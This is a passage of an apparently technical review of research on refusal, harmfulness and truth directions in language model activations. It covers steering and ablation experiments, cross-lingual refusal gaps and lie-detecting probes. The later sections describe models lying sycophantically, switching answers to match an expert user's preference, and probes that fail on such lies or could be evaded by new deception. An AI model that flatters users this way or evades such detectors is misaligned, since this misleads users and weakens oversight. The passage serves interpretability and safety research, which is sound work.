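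The choice of answer words weakens the evidence about the refusal direction. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a direction that raised both judged harm and the probability of "No" could give the same results. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem. It affects the evidence about the harmfulness direction less, because "Certainly" is not a refusal word. When the researchers posted a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may only elicit words with the meaning of refusal. They expected that without the fixed answer options, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still answer something like "No".

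A partial replication makes the result for the harmfulness direction less secure as well. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33 per cent of such answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 23 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In a stricter test on the Llama model, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

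Other evidence for a separate harm signal doesn't rely on steering. Zhao and colleagues found that further training that made models accept harmful instructions barely changed the signal. When they used the signal in a Qwen2 model to classify one set of harmful prompts designed to get past refusals, it was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. However, the harm signal may not be a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, and *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that subcategories of harm do not converge on one direction.

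### Harmful requests in other languages

Translation changes the wording of a request but not the harm it would do. A direction that expresses a judgement of harm should therefore respond to a harmful request in any language the model understands. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, and then rewrote them with local idioms and settings. For each language, the researchers computed the difference in means between harmful and safe prompts, and measured how much of the English difference it reproduced:

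retained component = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The table shows how far harmful prompts in other languages move the activations along the English refusal direction at layer 16, as a percentage of how far harmful English prompts move them. A negative value means the activations move in the opposite direction. The values for literal translations come first, followed by those for culturally adapted prompts.

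| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 / 1.9 | −0.6 / −2.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 | 3.7 / 2.4 |
| Llama | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | 5.8 / 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.1 / −2.3 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Every value is below 10 per cent except the one for Swahili in the Llama model, and at least half of the others are negative. Cultural adaptation never changed a value by more than about three points, so most of the loss comes with the change of language. The models also hardly ever refused. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was 1.05 per cent for literal prompts and 1.15 per cent for adapted ones.

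Poor comprehension could explain part of this. Native speakers who read the models' answers found repetition, unprompted switches of language and, in Amharic, corrupted script. But the Mistral model answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor comprehension does not explain every case. The measurements are also correlational, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge, and come from models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

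Steering experiments give more favourable results. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and found that directions computed in English, German, Chinese or Thai controlled refusal in nearly all of the others. Adding the English direction to a Gemma 2 model reduced the share of harmful requests it answered to zero in most languages. In Yoruba, the only language in which the models were already poorly aligned, the share fell from 58 to 28 per cent.

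These results are compatible with those of Oppong and colleagues. Steering shows that a model's later layers respond to the English direction whatever language the prompt is in, but not that harmful prompts in that language activate that direction by themselves. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that the direction computed from Bashkir prompts in one Qwen2.5 model had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one at the layer used for steering. Adding the English direction still cut the share of harmful Bashkir requests that the model answered from 88 to 41 per cent. The share fell from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik, and from 24 to 1 per cent in Belarusian, whose own direction was close to the English one.

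Directions from the poorly aligned languages did not work even on prompts in those same languages. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction while the model processed Bashkir prompts, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, well after the layer 30 used for steering, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that appears elsewhere.

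Aziz and colleagues found more of the signal than Oppong and colleagues did. Across 23 languages and three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9 per cent in languages with plenty of text online to 43.9 per cent in those with the least. But a direction computed from ten well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Harmful prompts in those other languages had smaller projections onto the direction, and refusal peaked only after a stronger push along it.

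The AUROC can be high even when projections are small. Suppose harmful English prompts average 10 units above harmless ones along a direction, and harmful Amharic prompts average only 1 unit above. The retained component could then be as low as 10 per cent. But if the harmful and harmless Amharic prompts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is still about 0.92. Small projections cannot explain the negative values in the table, which mean that harmful prompts fell below safe ones on average. Different prompts, and a direction pooled from ten languages instead of taken from English alone, may explain the negative values.

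A high AUROC could reflect a difference in topic rather than a judgement of harm. The harmful and harmless prompts in the study by Aziz and colleagues are translations of English sets that differ in topic, and translation preserves that difference. Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but their figures fit this explanation only loosely. In a Llama model, the two kinds of prompt were better separated in Yoruba than in German (scores of 0.32 and 0.22), yet the model answered 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German.

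### Is refusal downstream of a harm judgement?

A defender of the evaluative reading can accept that judged harm and refusal have separate directions. A model has to identify a request as harmful before it can refuse on that ground, so the refusal direction may carry the outcome of an earlier judgement. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" in this sense. Similarly, current in the wire between a smoke detector and its bell normally indicates smoke, even though anyone can ring the bell by applying a battery.

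If this is right, changing the harm representation should selectively change refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report such an effect in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They paired each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one, which limits the influence of topic. The resulting harm directions were similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and five Indian languages at layer 11. A refusal direction, computed by comparing refusals with helpful answers, was almost perpendicular to them.

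Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at every step of generation for prompts in the Indian languages. The model refused 65 per cent of the harmful prompts that it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 per cent of cases. Adding the harm direction worked best in the early and middle layers, with 93 per cent refused at layer 8 and 29 per cent at layer 14, as expected if the decision is largely settled by layer 14. This is good evidence that the model's representation of harm influences refusal. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries that influence, because adding the refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five attempts.

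Reblitz-Richardson tested which information refusal depends on by copying parts of the activations between matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. In OLMo-3, copying a 16-dimensional moral subspace reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal and not on wider moral content. However, the harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, and the gap between refusal and judgement is statistically uncertain because the experiment used only 42 pairs. In a Llama model, the moral subspace reproduced much more of the effect on refusal (85 per cent), along with 79 per cent of the effect on judgement.

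The same two models differed when Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction. OLMo's accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75), which is consistent with the direction carrying a signal that comes after the judgement or has little to do with it. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. The direction therefore seems to be entangled with moral judgement in Llama, so Llama provides better evidence for calling it evaluative.

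Two further findings would support the downstream account. The first is that, among requests on the same topic, the projection onto the refusal direction rises with the severity of the harm. OLMo's refusal rates showed no such pattern, at 0, 17, 0 and 17 per cent over four steps of increasing severity, but a model that refuses so rarely is a poor test. The second is that strengthening the harm representation no longer increases refusals when experimenters hold the projection onto the refusal direction at its ordinary value. This would indicate that the harm representation affects refusal through that direction.

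The link between representing a request as harmful and refusing it may also be weaker than developers want. *HARC* (2026) again found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and introduced further training to couple them. The direction for safety refusals also overlaps heavily with the one for questions a model cannot answer, which involve no harm, so a high projection onto it does not by itself indicate that the model has represented a request as harmful.

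## Is there one direction that separates true from false statements?

It is easier to check what a truth direction represents than a refusal direction, because people can disagree about whether a request is harmful. Researchers can generate thousands of simple factual statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and easily label them as true or false. Experiments with such statements provide evidence for a direction that separates true from false ones across many topics, at least in the middle and later layers of a model. The direction is much less reliable for statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic, and it is hard to distinguish from a direction for what people generally believe.

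### Early attempts to read truth from activations

The search began with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), who used models that are now long out of date. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they tried to identify, without labelled examples, which answers a model represents as correct. They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat human errors, and that people cannot label answers they are unable to evaluate.

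Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". Exactly one of them is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that add up to 1. The researchers fit a direction that minimises the following quantity, averaged over all questions:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

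The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Before fitting the probe, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation, so that the probe does not just detect the answer word.

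Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe fitted with labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored higher. The lowest possible score was therefore 50 per cent. A direction fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on the other tasks, about as accurate as directions fitted to each task separately.

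In one experiment, the researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. This could mean that CCS can recover knowledge that a model's answers contradict. However, the researchers add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have answered worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating the errors.

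Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did use labels. They expected models to represent whether a sentence is true because this helps predict what comes next. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements, then trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. It averaged 71 per cent accuracy with one model of about 7 billion parameters and 83 per cent with another. Methods that relied on the first model's output reached 56 per cent at most. Because the classifier was not linear, the result shows that activations contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along a single direction.

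### The problem with "not"

A truth direction should rank "Paris is in France" above "Paris is not in France", and "Paris is not in Japan" above "Paris is in Japan". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the early probes could not do this reliably. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and trained them mostly on statements without negation. The classifiers were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated versions of those statements. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the classifiers tended to get negated statements backwards.

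A classifier could make this mistake by detecting whether the things in a sentence belong together. Paris and France do, so it would give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It would give a low score to both sentences about Japan. It would therefore be right about every statement without "not" and wrong about every statement with it. More varied training data helped only a little. Classifiers trained on the original scientific facts and on negated statements about companies were still only 53 to 60 per cent accurate on the negated scientific facts.

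CCS failed in another way, reaching a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, it gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and statements with "not" an average of 0.04. These add up to about 1, so the probe had satisfied the consistency condition by detecting the word "not". Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this. That would have been more effective with a linear probe, because both groups would then have an average projection of zero, but these figures come from a small non-linear network.

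Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the difficulty is more general, because truth is not the only property that satisfies the consistency condition. In most pairs, for example, most people would accept exactly one of the two statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly warns that the most prominent difference left in the activations after the averages are subtracted may not be knowledge.

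### Statements designed to isolate truth

Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets of short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Each dataset follows one template and has a counterpart with the opposite wording, such as "is not in" for "is in" or "smaller than" for "larger than". They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

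To decide which activations to study in "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark used prompts that ended with a statement for the model to label as TRUE or FALSE. They ran the model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied its activations, one token and layer at a time, into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Copying moved the answer towards TRUE at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. They chose to study activations at the end of the statement, which can carry information about the whole statement but do not yet encode the model's answer.

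Their main probe, the mass-mean probe, computes the probability that a statement is true as σ(θ · x), where θ is the difference in means, x is the statement's activation vector and σ is the logistic function. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they use σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x) instead. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around the average for their class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary greatly for reasons unrelated to truth. They omit this correction when testing on a different dataset, because activations there may vary differently.

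A probe fitted to both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements was 97 per cent accurate on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording of the statements, and no activations, was 49 per cent accurate on the same test. Shared wording therefore cannot explain the probe's success.

The results were much worse when the training data contained only "larger than" statements. On "smaller than" statements, the probe was 7 per cent accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent accurate in the largest one. The wording-only classifier scored zero, presumably because a large number followed by a small one makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false. The probe in the 13-billion-parameter model seems to have learned much the same pattern. The same kind of failure occurred with "not". The natural remedy is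 to include both wordings in the training data.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions could change a model's answers. They gave the model statements about Spanish words to label as TRUE or FALSE, and added θ to the activations for false statements or subtracted it for true ones. They scaled θ so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. For false statements, the effect is

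effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for turning false statements into true ones and the second is for the reverse.

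| Training data and method | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, difference in means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities, CCS | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than, difference in means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

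The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference in means had much larger effects on the answers. The direction from number comparisons was also very accurate on Spanish words but had a weak effect in that model. The prompts explicitly asked for a verdict, so the experiment does not show that a model relies on these directions when it writes ordinary text.

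### One direction for truth and one that flips

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the failures with "not" might come from a second feature, such as close association, that goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a two-dimensional model. They describe an activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

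Here μ is the average for the statement's topic and type, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the direction that flips with negation. (In this model, the two vectors can have different lengths.) Multiplying out the signs gives four cases:

| Statement | τ | p | Sign along t_G (τ) | Sign along t_P (τp) |
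|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | − | + |

The sign along t_G always matches the truth of the statement. The sign along t_P is positive for both statements about France and negative for both about Japan, so it matches the truth of the statement once any "not" is removed. A feature for close association would behave the same way.

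The model also explains why early probes got negated statements backwards. For affirmative statements, the difference in means points along t_G + t_P. Suppose that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and let G and P be their squared lengths. Relative to the average for their type, statements then have the following dot products with t_G + t_P:

affirmative: G + P if true, −(G + P) if false

negated: G − P if true, −(G − P) if false

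A probe fitted to affirmative statements also works on negated ones only if G is greater than P, and the gap between true and false is then smaller for negated statements. If P and G are equal, the probe's direction does not separate true negated statements from false ones. If P is greater, true negated statements fall below false ones.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two-direction model on activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They averaged the activations of true and false statements for each topic and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. For affirmative statements alone, one direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. When they included negated statements, two directions together accounted for more than 60 per cent. The cosines of these directions with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third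 major direction. The same structure appeared in a Gemma model, a Llama 2 model and the base version of Llama 3.

A classifier built on t_G was 94 per cent accurate on topics left out of its training data. Logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements did just as well, so most of the improvement over earlier probes may come from the mixture. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither method had seen in training, the classifier was 75 per cent accurate and logistic regression was 70 per cent accurate. True and false statements about cities could still be separated after the researchers removed both directions. Some information about truth therefore lies elsewhere, probably in features specific to one topic.

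*Social Priors* (2026) reports that the general direction also separates true from false statements in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with an AUROC of 1.0 both within affirmative statements and within negated ones. Without refitting, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 in 15 further-trained versions of the model. However, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the median true-positive rate was only 50 per cent.

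### How the two directions change across layers

Most of these experiments used one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks use simple facts about cities but require increasing numbers of steps to check a statement. The last column of the table gives the share of all variation in the activations that lies along each task's own truth direction. These values are for layer 25 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied most closely.

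| What the statement requires | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | 1.1% |
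| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

In this Llama model, a probe fitted to simple affirmative facts was almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. But on negated facts, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly.

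Poulis and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of the truth-related variation lies along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38 per cent of it and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, they account for about 33 per cent each. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is shrinking. These shares can replace P and G in the formulas above. At layer 7, G − P is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, so the ranking of negated statements should be reversed. The difference is about zero at layer 12 and positive after that. The match is only approximate because the two directions need not be perpendicular, but the signs agree with the probe results.

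Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 in a slightly earlier Llama model of the same size. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. They describe the early layers as mainly capturing polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But in the sign table, t_P depends on truth and polarity together, so the early layers may be better described as capturing associations, such as the one between Paris and France.

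Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence in a Llama 2 model. In early layers, the directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for affirmative and negated sentences. They then became perpendicular, and finally aligned. For simple facts, these findings favour a single truth direction, but only in later layers. A claim about such a direction therefore needs to specify the layer, because a probe from layer 7 that is nearly perfect on affirmative sentences is detecting something other than truth.

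### Counting, arithmetic and missing knowledge

Truth directions appear in later layers for harder tasks and transfer less well between them. In the Llama model, probes for simple facts were almost perfect in early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and for longer lists of cities peaked in much later layers. With two cities, the probe's AUROC was about 1.0, possibly because the model can check whether both are in the named country without counting. Performance dropped with three cities and fell only slightly further with four or five.

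A probe fitted to five-city lists still had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, so the activations contained usable information about whether the statement was true. But a probe fitted to two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, close to guessing. Similarly, a probe fitted to one arithmetic operation worked well on its own task, less well on two operations and worse still on three. A probe fitted to two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Performance declined on harder tasks in all four models.

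Only some of these failures are evidence against a single truth direction. If a model cannot work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) by the end of the sentence, no direction can correctly represent whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer such questions, so the weak results on three operations may reflect poor arithmetic. The five-city lists are better evidence against a universal direction, because the information was present but a probe trained on an easier task missed it. However, the harder statements were also longer, and the probes covered only the last token.

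A lack of knowledge causes the same kind of problem for simple facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that standard probes assume every statement lies on one axis between true and false. If a statement is about a city that never appeared in the training data, the model may have no basis for accepting either the statement or its negation. The experimenter still labels it true or false, and so trains the probe on a distinction that the model doesn't make. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a related effect in small models, where the advantage of a full linear probe over a single axis found from matched pairs of true and false statements grows with the share of facts that a model cannot produce. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models.

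### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model processes a statement without being asked to evaluate it. Burns and colleagues had already noted that their method needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true. To test whether asking matters, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it.

The new directions had low cosine similarity to the old ones at most layers, and were almost perpendicular to them for simple facts. Probes fitted to bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at some layers. But truth directions from arithmetic now carried over better to simple facts. At layer 25 of the Llama model, the one-operation probe's average AUROC on the three simplest factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-operation probe, which had carried over poorly when fitted to bare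 statements, reached 0.96 with instructions. Counting over longer lists did not improve in the same way. In the Gemma models, the gains were clearest for probes fitted to the counting tasks and tested on simple facts.

Several controls help identify the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements, so the question alone is not enough to change them. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with a meaningless phrase or an instruction to read the sentence still moved the directions, though by less, and the probes did not work any better on other tasks. The improvement therefore seems to require both a request for a judgement and a place to give it.

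A probe may carry over well between statements about cities and statements about sums because the activation after "Answer:" represents the model's upcoming answer more than the truth of the statement. A model that is about to answer "yes" may be in much the same state in both cases. Marks and Tegmark avoided the end of the prompt for this reason. Testing the probes on statements that the model judges wrongly would help to separate truth from the upcoming answer. Poulis and colleagues leave the link to model behaviour for future work.

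### Truth, likelihood or common belief?

True sentences are often more likely to appear in text than false ones, so a truth direction might only represent how likely a sentence is. Negated statements are a good test of this. After "The city of Paris is not in", a Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and the log probability of a sentence correlated at 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions. For Spanish vocabulary, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A direction that represented only likelihood would therefore usually rank false negated statements above true ones.

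They also built a control dataset from text that was neither true nor false, ending each passage with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes fitted to this contrast worked on Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than guessing on datasets where the two conflict. This is strong evidence that the better truth probes detect more than likelihood. Yet adding the likelihood direction had large effects on TRUE and FALSE answers (last row of the intervention table). This may be because those tests used Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth are closely correlated.

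Azaria and Mitchell give a simple example of the difference between truth and likelihood. One of their models gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter. Their classifier nevertheless scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62, where 1 means true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) controls for likelihood more systematically, by preceding test questions with text chosen to make a wrong answer more likely than a right one. The next section covers further complications from lies, other kinds of truth and long conversations.

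Common belief is harder to rule out. Most people accept that the Earth is round, so a probe for common belief would pass the flat-Earth test too. Levinstein and Herrmann list several other properties that could produce the same results, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. The problem arises partly because researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and these are mostly statements people agree on. Marks and Tegmark concede that their datasets cannot separate truth from common belief, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that its probes capture an overlap between the two.

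*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares false statements that people of an earlier era believed with false statements that they did not. A probe that separates these two sets of statements is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, so the truth probe does not simply detect that some group of people once believed a statement. This comparison does not rule out that the truth probe detects what people believe today, because present-day belief coincides with truth in almost all the data used to fit such probes.

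In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact. Standard truth probes then gave similar results for these claims and for genuine knowledge. The claims were neither true nor widely believed by people, so the probes cannot depend only on truth or popular belief. They seem to track what the model has learned as fact from its training text. But the synthetic documents also made the claims common in that text, so the experiment cannot separate what a model represents as true from what its training data often asserted.

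## Does a truth direction hold for lies, other kinds of truth and long conversations?

Researchers have fitted most truth probes to simple, standalone factual statements. A lie detector would have to work in harder cases, such as when a model goes along with a user's mistake or plays a character for many messages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes across several kinds of truth and lying. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a truth direction through whole conversations. In both studies, probes that worked well on simple facts sometimes failed elsewhere or ranked false answers above true ones. These failures are evidence against a direction that keeps the same meaning in every context, but they do not rule out a more general representation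 of truth.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
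| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

They placed each statement in the assistant's reply, so that the model appeared to be making the claim. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They fitted logistic regression to its activations at layer 33, averaged over the reply.

The researchers also built two datasets of lies. The first concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question, adding a biography of the user (a Stanford physics professor, for example) and the answer the user preferred. If the model first chose A but switched to D when the user preferred D, the new answer counted as a lie. In the honest version,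 the same user preferred A and the model stayed with A. The model agrees with the user in both versions, so a probe cannot find the lie just by detecting agreement.

But switching to an expert's answer is not always a lie. Someone unsure of an answer might sensibly defer to a physics professor, and the model did switch more often when it was less confident. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model was confident, or only those it had first answered correctly. Both filters gave similar results.

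In the second dataset, "expectation-inverted", the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements, so the researchers count a true statement as a lie.

Probes nearly always had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were fitted to. They also transferred well among the five kinds of truth; a probe fitted to definitional statements, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies, and probes from earlier studies failed there too. A single probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each.

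On the inverted dataset, a probe that detected only literal truth should score close to 0, because the labels are reversed, while one that detected only whether the model was doing what the user expected should score close to 1. The actual figure was 0.55. A probe fitted to the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them the wrong way round. Some of the usual difference between true and false statements therefore seems to remain when the model is instructed to be dishonest.

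Ying and colleagues explain these results with the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which is that a model contains some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe fitted to one domain picks up a mixture of them.

### What failed transfer and a joint probe can show

Two domains can share a truth direction even if a probe fitted to one fails on the other. For example, probes fitted to affirmative statements labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true, but fitting to both kinds of statement together recovered a general truth direction that worked for both.

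A probe may also fail to transfer because of how researchers fit it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when researchers first projected the activations onto a few directions that vary with the character a model is playing. The choice of layer also matters, as Poulis and colleagues found with simple facts.

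The opposite inference is also unsafe. A probe that works in every domain used to fit it need not correspond to anything the model itself uses. Consider a model whose activations contain two numbers, each of which represents truth in only one domain:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Domain B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

The direction (1, 1) scores every true statement 1 and every false statement −1. It is a perfect joint probe, but the person who fitted it has added two separate signals together. The model's later layers might use each signal separately and never compute the sum. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what it encodes, so (1, 1) would still count as one. But it would not then be a foundational axis, because nothing in the model would depend on it.

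Here, as with negation, a probe fitted to one domain fails on the other, while a probe fitted to both succeeds. The joint probe's high scores therefore cannot show whether a real model has a shared truth direction or only separate ones. A better test is to leave one domain out of the fitting. When Ying and colleagues fitted probes to the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth, the probes scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the same Llama model. The researchers warn that new forms of deception may also escape a detector fitted to many domains.

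### Comparing probes by the scores they give

Ying and colleagues wanted to predict which probes would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity was of limited use because it was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including some that transferred almost perfectly. They attribute this to the activations having 8,192 dimensions but varying mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the thousands of other directions with little effect on their scores.

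Their alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by how much the activations vary:

cos_Σ(u, v) = (uᵀΣv) / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. If activations contain two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, the top of the fraction is

uᵀΣv = 100u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The probes u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, which suggests that they are nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give the second number weights of opposite sign, but that number hardly varies, so they give most statements similar scores.

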